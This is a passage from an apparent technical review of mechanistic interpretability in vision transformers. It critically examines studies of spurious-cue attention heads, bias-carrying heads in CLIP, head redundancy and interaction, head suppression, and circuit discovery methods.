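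The ranking of heads is reproducible. Maliha and Hougen repeated the scoring three times with different random samples of pictures, and the rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94. But the samples included only pictures that the model classified correctly, where the background either helped or did no decisive harm. The score therefore can't distinguish heads that supply misleading background information from those that supply helpful information.

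### A head that attends to the corner of an X-ray

Hospitals often print letters or codes in the corner of an X-ray. A classifier could learn to recognise the hospital from the code and guess the diagnosis from how common each disease is there. It would then fail at another hospital. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for a head that carries this cue. Unlike Maliha and Hougen, they started their search from attention.

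They ran a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet on chest X-rays and compared its 144 heads. On an X-ray with letters in the top-left corner, head 10 of layer 8 (counting from 1) gave one patch there an attention weight of 0.346, which is 68 times an even share. The highest weight that any other head gave to a single patch was 0.124.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then took 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection. For each one, they divided the head's average attention to the nine patches in the top-left corner by its average attention to the 36 patches in the centre, where the lungs are. They labelled the 123 images with a ratio above 2 "spurious" and the other 77 "normal". The average ratio was 57.5 in the spurious group and 0.77 in the normal group. The paper reports p < 0.0001, but the test is circular because the same ratio defined the two groups.

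The ratio also exaggerates the behaviour. On the flagged images, the nine corner patches received an average weight of 0.0164 each, or about 15% of the head's attention in total. This is roughly three times an even share. The ratio is much higher because the centre received almost no attention.

To find out what the head responds to, the researchers edited the corner. They first covered it with a plain grey square. Attention to the lungs rose almost eightfold, but attention to the corner also rose, presumably because the square contrasted with its surroundings. They then used inpainting, which fills the area with texture copied from nearby tissue. This lowered attention to the corner in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on the flagged images and stayed about the same on the others (0.99).

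The inpainting result is decent evidence that the head responds to something in the corner. Of Muhumuza and Kalenzi's two names for the head, "corner-contrast detector" fits the evidence better than "annotation-reader", which is too strong. Although print is the obvious candidate, a head that reads print shouldn't attend more to a blank grey square. Among the image properties they tested, high contrast within the corner predicted the behaviour, while brightness there was lower on the flagged images.

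### What happened when they removed it

Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested whether the head affects diagnoses by removing it from two classifiers that other developers had trained on X-rays. One has five labels, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart, and the other detects only pneumonia. They also removed three heads together from the first classifier. The table shows how often the predicted label changed.

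| Heads removed | Classifier | All 200 images | 123 flagged | 77 others | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 10 | Five labels | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Layer 8, head 10 | Pneumonia only | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| Three heads | Five labels | 10.0% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

They conclude that the network has a mechanism for reading annotations that is "completely invisible to output-level evaluation" because many other components carry the same information.

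The p-values don't support this, because they compare the flagged images with the others, not the classifier with and without the head. Removing the head did change 10 of the 200 labels, and removing three heads changed about twice as many. Muhumuza and Kalenzi give no confidence intervals, but their counts imply 95% intervals for the share of labels changed of 2.7% to 9.0% for one head and 6.6% to 14.9% for three. Whether these effects are large depends on what removing any other head would do, and the study has no random control. It also doesn't report whether the changed labels became more or less accurate.

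Comparing the two groups still makes sense, because if the head passes on information about the print, removing the head should matter more on images where it attends to the print. A p-value of 0.340 means that if the groups did not really differ, there would be a 34% chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one. The data would therefore be unsurprising if there were no difference, but they may be just as unsurprising if there were a substantial one, and the p-value can't distinguish the two cases.

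An interval for the difference is more informative. Removing the head changed labels 0.3 percentage points less often on the flagged images than on the others. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about 8 points less often to 6 points more often. With only 5% of labels changing overall, this range includes effects that would matter a great deal. Suppose the removal really changed 10% of labels on flagged images and 5% on the others. A study with these group sizes would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. For the three heads, the interval is wider still, from 12 points less often to 7 points more often. (The two group percentages for the three heads correspond to 12 and 9 images, which add up to 21 rather than the 20 implied by the overall figure, so one of them is slightly off.)

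Label changes alone would give a p-value above 0.9 for the single head in the first classifier, so the reported 0.340 must come from a different measure, probably the change in the classifier's confidence. Confidence could reveal smaller effects than label changes can, but the paper gives only its average change over all images, a drop of about 0.01, so readers cannot calculate an interval for the difference between the groups. To show that an effect is absent, researchers would have to name the smallest difference that matters and collect enough images for the interval to exclude it.

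### Other reasons for finding no difference

Even a much larger study might have found no difference, for reasons other than redundancy. The most basic is that the classifiers may not use the print. Muhumuza and Kalenzi inpainted the corners to see how the head's attention changed, but they don't report testing whether the classifiers' diagnoses changed too. If the diagnoses stay the same without the print, the classifiers aren't using it as a shortcut, so no head can be carrying one. This is quite possible because the classifiers learned from other collections, and a classifier that had learned to recognise one hospital's stamp wouldn't necessarily react to another's.

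The researchers also identified the head in one network but removed the head with the same number from others, where it may behave differently. When they fine-tuned the original model themselves, the head still attended to the corner in 121 of the 123 flagged images. But they report no such check for the two classifiers from which they removed the head.

Removing all three heads together also doesn't test whether several heads carry the same cue. Muhumuza and Kalenzi describe all three as carriers of the annotation signal, but they chose two of them, in layers 7 and 9, only because their attention was unusually focused. These two heads never put more than about 0.09 of their attention on any one patch, and they attended over much shorter distances than the first head. The paper reports no corner-to-lung ratio for them.

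Redundancy is still a reasonable hypothesis, since other heads may supply the same information or later layers may compensate by self-repair. But the null result doesn't favour redundancy over the simpler explanations. Muhumuza and Kalenzi argue that the result rules out a weak signal because the image edits had already established the head's behaviour, but those edits established only what the head attends to.

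### Whether such heads are universal

Muhumuza and Kalenzi call these heads "a universal property of ViT-family architectures". They repeated the search on the same 200 X-rays with two more models and found a head that favoured the corner in each. The head in DeiT-Base did so on 88% of the images and the one in the larger ViT-L/16 on 80%, compared with 62% for the head in the original model. The original head also favoured the corner on 79% of 200 X-rays from another collection.

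This is useful evidence that the attention pattern occurs in more than one network and set of images, but three models are far too few for a universal claim. Even if they were a random sample of all vision transformers, finding the pattern in all three would be compatible with only about 30% of such models having it. They aren't a random sample, because all three have nearly the same design, and models with restricted attention, such as Swin, could differ. The search also makes a match easier to find, because it picks the most suitable head from 144 or more in each network.

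The claim also covers only attention, because the paper reports no ablations in DeiT-Base or ViT-L/16. It shows that a head attending to the corner recurs in these models, but it doesn't show that the head passes information about the print to a diagnosis. As with the fixed-offset heads, a recurring attention pattern may not affect the prediction.

### Axis labels and colour bars on spectrograms

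Bahador (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images*, studied printed marks in a more controlled setting, using 100,000 synthetic spectrograms, which plot the frequencies in a sound over time. Each contained a chirp, a tone whose pitch changes. The plots also had titles, axis labels and colour bars, which Bahador included as irrelevant content. The vision transformer had to predict the chirp's start time and its first and last frequencies, so the task was regression rather than classification.

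Bahador inspected attention maps and found early heads that attend to particular marks. In layer 1, head 1 attends to text and head 5 to colour bars. Some heads in layers 2 to 4 attend to edges, corners or parts of the colour bar. Some heads in layers 4 and 6 to 11 attend only to the chirp.

Bahador then disabled each head in turn by setting its query, key and value weights to zero, so that it could no longer pass on anything about the image. Bahador measured performance by the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and correct numbers. Disabling a head raised the error by an average of 0.11% in layers 1 to 3 (standard deviation 0.09%) and 0.34% in layer 6 (standard deviation 0.02%).

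Bahador interprets this as specialisation, in which heads in the middle of the network contribute to the task and many early heads respond to irrelevant marks. The direction is plausible, but both effects are tiny. A 0.34% increase in squared error corresponds to an increase of about 0.17% in the typical size of an error. The figures are also averages over layers, so they don't show whether the text head matters more or less than its neighbours. Heads in the early layers vary a lot, with a standard deviation nearly as large as the average.

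The low importance of early heads fits the idea that a head can attend to a mark without affecting the answer. In this task, that may be because the labels and colour bars don't help to predict the chirp, so training doesn't teach the network to use them. The hospital stamp, by contrast, can predict the diagnosis in the training data. The spectrograms therefore can't show what happens to a head that attends to a useful but misleading cue. To test this, researchers could make the colour bar predict the start time during training, then remove that correlation and disable the heads that attend to the bar.

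### Heads that carry gender in CLIP

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, chose heads by what each head adds to the image vector. Using a CLIP ViT-L/14 and 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations, they averaged each head's output over the pictures of each occupation and compared the result with text vectors for the occupation and for words such as "woman" and "man". They selected four heads in the last three layers this way, then replaced each one's direct contribution with its average over all the pictures.

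Cramér's V measures the bias here. It is 0 if the predicted occupations are distributed identically for men and women, and 1 if gender and prediction are as closely linked as possible. Its average over the occupations with a significant gender difference fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose from 64.30% to 64.72%. In ten runs with four random heads from the same layers, V stayed at 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

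The overall change was small, but predictions for some occupations changed far more. The intact model recognised only 13.4% of female doctors as doctors and called 78.2% of them nurses. After the ablation, these figures were 29.6% and 55.3%. The share of male doctors recognised as doctors hardly changed, rising from 37.2% to 38.3%. Ablating only head 4 of the last layer raised the share of female doctors recognised as doctors to 26.3%, so most of the effect came from that head. However, accuracy on pictures of nurses fell by 5.4 points, so the model had partly been using gender to recognise nurses.

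Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of two thresholds for choosing heads and kept the one that reduced V most without lowering accuracy. They used the same pictures for this as for the final test, so the selection was partly circular. The random control doesn't correct for this, because the random sets weren't selected this way. Still, if random sets vary with a standard deviation of 0.002, the best of 2,400 would typically reduce V by only about 0.007, much less than the observed 0.019. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain the reduction, though a test on new pictures would be better.

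The same procedure didn't work for age. Ablating three heads lowered the measure for age only from 0.224 to 0.222, and it slightly increased the age difference among security guards, the occupation where that difference was largest. Yasser and colleagues suggest that information about age may be spread over more heads, but acknowledge that their method may have missed the right ones. Yeo and colleagues also found only a small average effect for gender, so the results for doctors and nurses shouldn't be taken as typical.

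### From attending to a cue to using it

To pass a cue on to the decision, a head must attend to the cue, and its output must carry information about the cue and change the class scores. Muhumuza and Kalenzi's image edits and Bahador's attention maps concern only attention. The gender study began with the content of the heads' outputs, then used ablation to test their direct effect on the scores. CIGMA chose heads by their effect on predictions, so removing them was bound to have some effect, but this didn't establish that they carry information about the background.

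The X-ray images would allow a test of the whole path. Let $x$ be an X-ray, $x'$ the same X-ray with the print inpainted, and $s$ the classifier's score for a diagnosis. The difference $s(x)-s(x')$ measures how much the diagnosis depends on the print. Now run the classifier on $x$, but patch in the head's output from $x'$, and call the resulting score $s_h(x)$. The share of the dependence that this patch removes is

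$$R_h=\frac{s(x)-s_h(x)}{s(x)-s(x')} .$$

If the denominator is close to zero, the classifier doesn't depend on the print in that image, however strongly the head attends to it. If the denominator is large and $R_h$ is close to 1, replacing this head's output is enough to remove the print's influence. If the denominator is large and $R_h$ is close to zero, the print affects the diagnosis mainly through other components, or those components compensate for the change in this head. Only this last result would support Muhumuza and Kalenzi's conclusion that the shortcut exists and persists without this head. Patching several heads at once could then show which other heads contribute to it.

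## Heads that cooperate, duplicate or interfere

When removing a head has no effect, another head may be supplying the same information. This is one possible explanation for the results on the fixed-offset heads in ImageNet classifiers and on the head that attends to the corner of X-rays, but neither study tested it properly. A proper test requires removing heads together and comparing the result with removing each one alone.

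### Why single removals miss duplicates

Suppose a model has to tell gulls from crows, and heads A and B can each supply the information that a bird has webbed feet. On a picture of a gull, a later layer adds 3 points to "gull" if at least one head supplies this information. Without those points, "gull" trails "crow" by 1, and with them it leads by 2. Removing either head alone changes nothing, because the other still supplies the information. Removing both makes the model answer "crow". A researcher who removed one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

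Two other arrangements give different results. In the first, the heads cooperate. A supplies "webbed feet", B supplies "white plumage", and the later layer adds its 3 points only if it receives both. In the second, the heads oppose each other. A adds 3 points to "gull" because of the bird, and B adds 3 points to "crow" because of the ploughed field behind it. The table shows the score for "gull" minus the score for "crow".

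| | Duplicates | Cooperating | Opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads present | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Without A | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| Without B | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Without either | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If $D(S)$ is the drop in this lead when the heads in set $S$ are removed, the interaction between A and B is

$$I(A,B)=D(\{A,B\})-D(\{A\})-D(\{B\}).$$

It is 3 for the duplicates, −3 for the cooperating heads and 0 for the opposing heads, whose contributions add up. Removing one head at a time is enough to find opposing heads, but removing both at once would hide them because the lead stays at −1.

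*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of cancellation in a small network trained on handwritten digits. One neuron was very active on pictures of a 3 but had little net effect on the score for "3", because the strong positive and negative paths from it to that score nearly cancelled out. A component with almost no net effect may therefore still have strong effects along individual paths.

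Searching for duplicate heads soon requires a lot of computation. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs, which is a manageable number to test, but it has 487,344 sets of three. Testing only pairs would miss these larger groups. If any one of three heads is enough, removing two of them changes nothing, so all the pairwise interactions are zero. Researchers therefore need some reason to suspect particular heads, such as the matching attention patterns of the two upward-attending heads in Li and colleagues' classifier.

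### Removing heads in large groups

*Beyond Head Importance* scores the heads of video transformers by removing a random quarter of them in each trial. This method finds some duplicate heads but can miss larger groups of them. In a group of five duplicates, removing one head matters only if the other four are also removed, which happens in about 1 in 256 of the trials that remove that head. Each head is removed in about 750 trials, so only about three would show that it matters, and its average score would be close to that of a head that does nothing.

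The paper also contains direct evidence that such scores can miss the effect of a group. In one model, V-JEPA, removing the top quarter of heads by importance lowered accuracy at recognising actions by 34.3 points, while removing the quarter that attend to the nearest positions in the image lowered it by 43.6. If each head contributed separately, removing the top-ranked set would lower accuracy at least as much as removing any other set of the same size. The test used only about 280 videos, but the 9.3-point gap is still a difference of about 26 videos.

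The local heads also seem to do something fairly simple. A further test replaced each head's attention weights with a fixed pattern that depends only on the distance and direction between two positions. The head could still collect information from the video, but it could no longer adapt its attention to the video. This recovered 56% of the accuracy lost by removing the local heads, compared with 27% for the top-ranked heads. Much of the local heads' contribution may therefore come from pooling information from neighbouring patches, which many heads can do for one another. The fixed-offset heads in image classifiers could work the same way, so that a model can do without any one of them but not without all of them.

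There is some evidence of duplication in image models too. *SHViT* (2024) describes tests on DeiT-type classifiers that removed one or more heads from a layer without retraining, in some cases leaving only the most important head. In a small distilled DeiT, many heads in the later layers were redundant, while removing heads from the early layers hurt performance more. Leaving only one head removes all the duplicates within a layer at once, though heads in other layers can still compensate.

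Książek and colleagues compared the outputs of heads in a small and a base-sized model along their main directions of variation. Heads from the smaller model lay near most of the area that the larger model's heads occupied. They suggest that the smaller model covers the same space more sparsely, which would mean that many of the extra heads in the larger model do similar things. Two heads with similar outputs may be duplicates, but whether one can replace the other depends on how later layers use them.

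### Four relations between CLIP's heads

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers*, sort the late heads of two OpenCLIP models by four relations:

- **Expertise:** a head responds strongly to a small region that matters for the task, such as a letter or the outline of an object.
- **Collaboration:** two groups of heads attend to different parts of the same object, such as a dog's ears and its eyes, and cover it better together.
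- **Interference:** a head attends to trees, grass or other surroundings that have nothing to do with the object and may mislead the model.
- **Redundancy:** a head attends to the same regions as other heads and adds little to what they supply.

Collaboration and redundancy are relations between heads, whereas whether a head is an expert or interferes depends on the task. For example, a head that supplies information about scenery interferes when the task is to name a bird but is an expert when the task is to name the country.

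Lu and colleagues measure each head's expertise on a dataset with an expert coefficient. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the coefficients in the last four layers range from near 0 to about 0.5 in ViT-B/16 and 0.7 in ViT-L/14. Heads with high coefficients are candidates for a role in recognizing digits. To confirm that role, researchers would have to show that removing these heads harms digit recognition more than it harms other tasks, and more than removing the same number of randomly chosen late heads does.

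To test redundancy, Lu and colleagues compare two ablations. Removing the heads they call redundant hardly changed where the model attended in the pictures, while removing an equal number of random heads visibly distorted the attention. This shows that the first set is dispensable for maintaining the attention pattern, but a set of heads that do nothing would give the same result. In the gull example, we can identify A and B as duplicates because the answer changes when both are gone. The equivalent test here would remove the supposedly redundant heads, then also remove the heads they duplicate, and measure the class scores.

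The test of interference is more convincing. Lu and colleagues removed the interfering heads from ViT-B/16 and measured its accuracy on Waterbirds. They also removed random heads in five trials.

| | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 47.04% | 76.60% |
| Random heads removed | 49.90 ± 2.47% | 76.16 ± 1.26% |
| Interfering heads removed | 60.12% | 83.32% |

Worst-group accuracy rises by 13.1 points, compared with 2.9 for the random heads. The gain is about four standard deviations above the random average, although a standard deviation from five trials is rather uncertain. It is close to the gains that Gandelsman et al. and Yeo et al. got in a model of the same size by removing heads whose phrases suggested a location or background.

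Removing the heads raised average accuracy by 6.7 points. If the whole gain came from the half of the pictures where bird and background don't match, accuracy on that half rose by about 13.4 points, which is nearly the same as the gain in the worst group. This is consistent with the heads supplying misleading background and little else of use for this task. It doesn't prove it, because accuracy on the matched pictures could also have changed, and the figures apply to the heads as a group.

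### When several heads share a caption

Lu and colleagues also give every head in the last four layers of ViT-B/16 a caption describing what it responds to. Some captions are specific. Head 9 of layer 11 responds to numbers, head 11 of the same layer to letters and head 6 to mountainous regions (they number both layers and heads from 0). Many others are nearly interchangeable:

| Head | Caption, in short |
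|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 5 | Vibrant and contrasting colours |
| Layer 8, head 8 | Bright and contrasting colours |
| Layer 10, head 6 | Vibrant and contrasting colours |
| Layer 10, head 8 | Vibrant and contrasting colours |
| Layer 10, head 11 | Vibrant and contrasting colours |
| Layer 11, head 10 | High colour contrast |

Of the 48 captions, 15 mention some kind of contrast. The heads with these captions may be duplicates, or they may supply different information that the captions are too coarse to distinguish. Colourful pictures are common among photographs, so two heads that respond to quite different things could both have colourful pictures among their strongest examples. The captions don't show which explanation is correct, and a caption shared by four heads doesn't establish a distinct role for any of them.

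Very specific captions have the opposite weakness. Head 4 of layer 8 supposedly responds to heart shapes, and head 2 to the veins in an eye. It would be odd for one of a model's 144 heads to be devoted to eye veins. More likely, a few striking pictures dominated the examples on which the caption was based.

Lu and colleagues extend the four relations to DeiT and Swin, but only with captions and attention maps. All their accuracy experiments use CLIP. The maps show heads in both models that fit each description, and they conclude only that similar relations "may also emerge" in other designs. Since people can find heads with overlapping or complementary attention in almost any transformer, this is weak evidence that the relations affect what DeiT and Swin predict. Some of the Swin captions are also too vague to test. According to one, a head favours lively, colourful pictures with a clear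 subject, whether in the countryside or in a city, which would fit a large share of all photographs.

### Suppressing each of 144 heads in turn

Lu and colleagues looked for interfering heads in the last four layers, while Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched the whole image encoder in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*. They used a Chinese version of CLIP with a ViT-B encoder, suppressed each of the encoder's 144 heads in turn, and measured how well the model found the right picture for a caption. They scored this by mean recall, the average of how often the right picture ranks first, in the top five and in the top ten.

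The intact model scored 79.9%. Suppressing head 6 of layer 11 raised this to 81.1%, the largest gain, and suppressing head 1 of the same layer lowered it to 76.2%, the largest loss. Suppressing most heads had very little effect, changing the score by no more than 0.2 points for 99 of the 144. Suppression lowered the score by at least one point for eleven heads, and seven of these were in the last layer, which has almost nothing after it that could compensate for their loss.

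The small effects may partly reflect the method. Lin and colleagues don't delete a head's output. They multiply its attention to the patches by 0.1 and then rescale the weights so that they add up to one again. If a head gives the class token a weight of $c$, the patches' share afterwards is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-c)}{c+0.1\,(1-c)} .$$

For a head that splits its attention evenly between the class token and the patches, the patches' share falls from 50% to 9%. For a head that gives the class token only 2%, the patches' share falls from 98% to 83%. The second head continues almost as before, so it would look unimportant regardless of what it supplies.

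Lin and colleagues then suppressed all the heads whose individual suppression had raised the score. By the rounded figures, 63 heads meet this condition, 40 of them with gains of 0.2 points or less. They chose the heads on a set of 1,000 picture and caption pairs and also measured the result on a separate test set:

| Mean recall | Set used to choose the heads | Separate test set |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 79.9% | 81.1% |
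| All "harmful" heads suppressed | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| Gain | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The gain persists on new data but is smaller, as expected if some of the heads had seemed harmful by chance. The 1.2-point gain from a single head was not tested on new data. It is probably an overestimate, because it is the best of 144 results on the selection set.

The gains from suppressing single heads also aren't additive. The five largest sum to 4.6 points and all 63 sum to about 17, yet suppressing the 63 heads together gained only 2.6. Chance explains part of this gap, and interactions between heads must explain the rest. Several heads may interfere in the same way, so suppressing a second one adds little, or heads that are dispensable one at a time may be necessary as a group. A search over combinations of heads did better on the test set, reaching 83.8% with about 40 heads suppressed.

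### Harmful for which task

A head that interferes with retrieval may be harmless in a classifier, because retrieval ranks pictures for a given caption, while classification ranks classes for a given picture. If a head makes one picture more similar to every text by the same amount, that picture rises in the rankings for unrelated captions, which harms retrieval. In classification, the scores of all the classes rise equally, so the answer stays the same.

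Lin and colleagues tested classification separately, using English CLIP models. They added 500 ImageNet training pictures to the data for choosing heads and repeated the search. Suppressing the chosen heads raised accuracy on the ImageNet validation set from 68.1% to 69.2% in ViT-B, from 72.6% to 74.1% in ViT-L and from 76.2% to 77.3% in ViT-H. These small gains show that some combinations of heads do more harm than good on average. However, the researchers suppressed whole sets of heads and did not identify what the individual heads contribute.

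The benefit of suppressing heads also depends on the type of picture. When Lin and colleagues used everyday photographs to choose which heads to suppress, the ViT-B model improved on nine kinds of natural picture. On pictures of computer code, however, the share of captions for which it ranked the right picture first fell from 27.7% to 20.3%, so at least some of the suppressed heads had been useful there.

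In the video study, the effect of removing heads also depended on the task. Removing the least important quarter of heads raised action-recognition accuracy by 3.9 to 12.9 points in the four models. Some of this gain comes from choosing the heads with importance scores computed on the same test videos. When the same heads were removed for a second task, recognising musical instruments, accuracy changed by between −5.2 and +0.8 points.

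A head that lowers the score of the right answer may still be useful. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues cite the language model GPT-2 small, in which some heads copy the correct name to the output while others suppress the word the model is about to predict, apparently to prevent overconfidence. Removing a suppressing head could raise accuracy on one test but make the model's probabilities less reliable.

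### Whether a head keeps its relation to the others

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) tested how stable such labels are in four language models from the Llama 3 family. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open) and adjusted all the gates together to improve the model's predictions. They did this twice, once with a slight push towards open gates and once with a slight push towards closed ones. A head is facilitating if its gate stays open despite the push to close it, interfering if its gate stays closed despite the push to open it, and irrelevant if its gate follows the push each time.

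Duplicate heads should give unstable results under this method. In the gull example, the push towards closed gates would close either A's gate or B's, and the other would have to stay open. If A's gate closed in one run and B's in the next, each head would be classed as facilitating in one run and irrelevant in the other.

Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting ten times per model and task from different random starting points and found that heads' roles often changed between runs. On a test of syntax, 68% to 73% of the heads were facilitating in at least one run, but only 0.7% to 1.5% were in all ten. Results were more consistent for mathematics, where 18% to 38% were facilitating in all ten runs. On every task, at most 1.3% of heads were interfering in all ten runs, although up to 59% were in at least one.

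Requiring the same result in all ten runs is strict, since a head that came out as facilitating in 90% of runs would pass only about a third of the time. The fitting may also settle on different solutions for reasons unrelated to duplication. Still, the model was identical in every run, so much of the variation must depend on which other gates were open. If CLIP's heads behave similarly, a list of interfering heads describes the intact network, and removing the first few could change which of the others still interfere.

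## Circuits for single image classes

Removing whole heads may be too coarse a test if a head's contribution depends on which other heads are present. A head sends the same output to every later component, and perhaps only one of them uses it to recognise a gull. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska et al., 2026) therefore tests the connections between components one at a time. Its method, Automatic Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), looks for a circuit, which here means a small set of connections that is enough for a vision transformer to recognise one class.

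### One shared input for all the heads in a layer

Vi-CD treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLP blocks. Each component connects to all later ones because the residual stream is a running sum of all earlier outputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studies circuits in a transformer that, like a ViT-B, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. It counts $1+13b$ terms in the sum that reaches an attention block after $b$ earlier layers: the starting vector, plus the outputs of 12 heads and one MLP block from each earlier layer.

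If each head received every term through its own connection, the heads alone would have

$$12\sum_{b=0}^{11}(1+13b)=10{,}440$$

incoming connections. Vi-CD instead adds an input node that the heads in a layer share, so each term arrives once per layer rather than 12 times. By this count, the whole graph shrinks from about 11,600 connections to about 2,200.

This saves a lot of computation, because Vi-CD has to test every connection at least once. But it loses detail about heads. If a head in layer 3 supplies something that only one head in layer 8 uses, Vi-CD can find the connection from the first head to layer 8's shared input, but it can't identify which of the 12 heads there uses it.

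### The rule for dropping a connection

For each class, Żukowska and colleagues took 128 photographs that the model classifies correctly. They paired each with a copy in which software had removed the object and filled the gap to match the surroundings. To remove a connection, Vi-CD runs the model on the original photograph but gives the receiving component the sender's output from the copy.

The procedure follows ACDC, a method for language models that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced:

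1. Start with the full graph and work backwards from the output.
2. Remove one connection temporarily, leaving all earlier removals in place.
3. Measure how much this changes the model's output.
4. If the change is below a threshold, drop the connection for good. Otherwise, restore it.

ACDC measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the intact model $G$ and those of the current graph $H$. It drops a connection $e$ if

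$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau .$$

Vi-CD uses the change in the target class's logit instead. One of its appendices states the rule backwards, with small changes leading to inclusion, but this must be a mistake because it would keep the connections that make no difference. The threshold differs between classes, and Żukowska and colleagues chose it to make the circuit as small as possible while keeping over 80% of the model's performance.

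### How small the circuits are

In a supervised ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits classified pictures of their target class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the connections. The results were similar in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. The best competing method, EAP-IG, needed about ten times as many connections to reach comparable accuracy.

EAP-IG estimates the effect of every connection from gradients instead of testing each one. This is much faster, but it can miss duplicate connections. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that changing one of two duplicates has no effect while the other is intact, so a gradient method scores both near zero and may discard both. A method that removes connections one at a time drops the first duplicate but keeps the second, because removing the second would now have an effect. Vi-CD's advantage is therefore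 what one would expect if vision transformers contain many duplicates.

It doesn't prove that they do, because gradient methods have other problems. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared EAP-IG with ACDC in language models. In the larger models, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. They point out that ranking connections independently can select connections that don't form a path.

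### What inpainting leaves out

The copies keep their backgrounds, so a connection that carries only background information carries almost the same information for both pictures. Replacing one version with the other changes almost nothing, so Vi-CD drops the connection. Żukowska and colleagues intended this because they wanted circuits for objects, but as a result their circuits can't show whether a class depends on the background-driven heads discussed earlier.

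It also changes what "fewer than 10% of the connections" means, because the dropped connections still carry the model's response to the copy, including the water behind a gull. The circuit only has to add the information that the gull is there, and the rest of the graph supplies the scene. Random circuits did poorly at small sizes, so the scene alone wasn't enough to identify the class, but it may still have helped.

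A different kind of copy could produce a different circuit. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC and two other methods were very sensitive to the choice of replacement activations. On two tiny transformers with known algorithms, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with those from another input, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. For images, it would be useful to compare replacing only the object with replacing the whole photograph, since the latter could add connections that carry information about the background to the circuit.

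### Recognising a class or always favouring it

Accuracy on a single class is a weak test, because a circuit that labels every picture "gull" scores 100% on gulls. Vi-CD's rule for dropping connections doesn't prevent this, since it uses only the target class's logit. It could keep a connection that raises the "gull" logit for any bird, or even for any object.

For the most relevant check, reported in an appendix, Żukowska and colleagues merged pairs of class circuits in CLIP, drawn from ten ImageNet classes, and ran each merged circuit on pictures of both classes. They report that the merged circuits could tell the two classes apart without further training. If each circuit had simply favoured its own class on every picture, the merged circuit would have given the same answer for pictures of both classes.

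However, one of the two circuits could still be adding the same amount to its class's score on every picture. Suppose the "church" circuit always adds 2 points to "church", while the "gull" circuit adds 4 points to "gull" only when the picture shows a gull. The merged circuit would classify both kinds of picture correctly, even though the "church" circuit cannot distinguish churches from anything else. Merging can also create paths that neither circuit had alone, if one contributes the connection into a component and the other the connection out of it. A more direct test would run the "gull" circuit on pictures of churches and crows and count how often it outputs "gull".

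Żukowska and colleagues also searched for circuits on sets of pictures that mixed two classes. Most of the connections they found also appeared in the circuits for both classes, and they take this as a sign that telling two classes apart uses the same pathways as recognising each one. But they compared each mixed circuit with every connection that appeared in any run for a class. A connection that enters a circuit by chance in 10% of runs has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs, so much of this overlap could be accidental.

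### Overlap between circuits

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

For example, if one circuit contains connections 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another contains 1, 2, 3 and 5, they share three of the five distinct connections, so $J=0.6$, even though three quarters of each circuit's connections are shared. Two circuits of equal size with $J=0.8$ share about 89% of their connections.

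Circuits for related classes overlapped more than circuits for unrelated ones. The Pembroke corgi circuit was much closer to the Cardigan corgi circuit than to the revolver circuit, which was closest to the circuits for rifles. This suggests that the circuits reflect something about the classes, but it doesn't rule out fixed bonuses. The model's score directions for the two corgi breeds are probably similar, so connections that always push towards one breed would also push towards the other.

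Żukowska and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times for each class, each time with a different sample of 128 photographs. Circuits for the same class had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, far above the 0.05 or so expected for two random circuits that each contain 10% of the connections. Of the connections (presumably those that appeared in at least one circuit), 34.5% appeared in at least 90% of the runs for the same class.

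They attribute the remaining differences to redundancy in the model. If two connections supply the same information, a circuit needs only one of them, so different runs may keep different ones. On this view, a class has many valid circuits, and each search finds one.

Alternatively, the method may be unstable. Suppose a class has 60 connections with large effects and 60 with effects right at the threshold, and none of them are duplicates. Every run keeps the first 60 and about half of the others, and which half depends on the sample. Two circuits would then have about 90 connections each and share about 75 of the 105 they contain between them, for a similarity of 0.71. Noise at the threshold can therefore produce the observed overlap without any redundancy.

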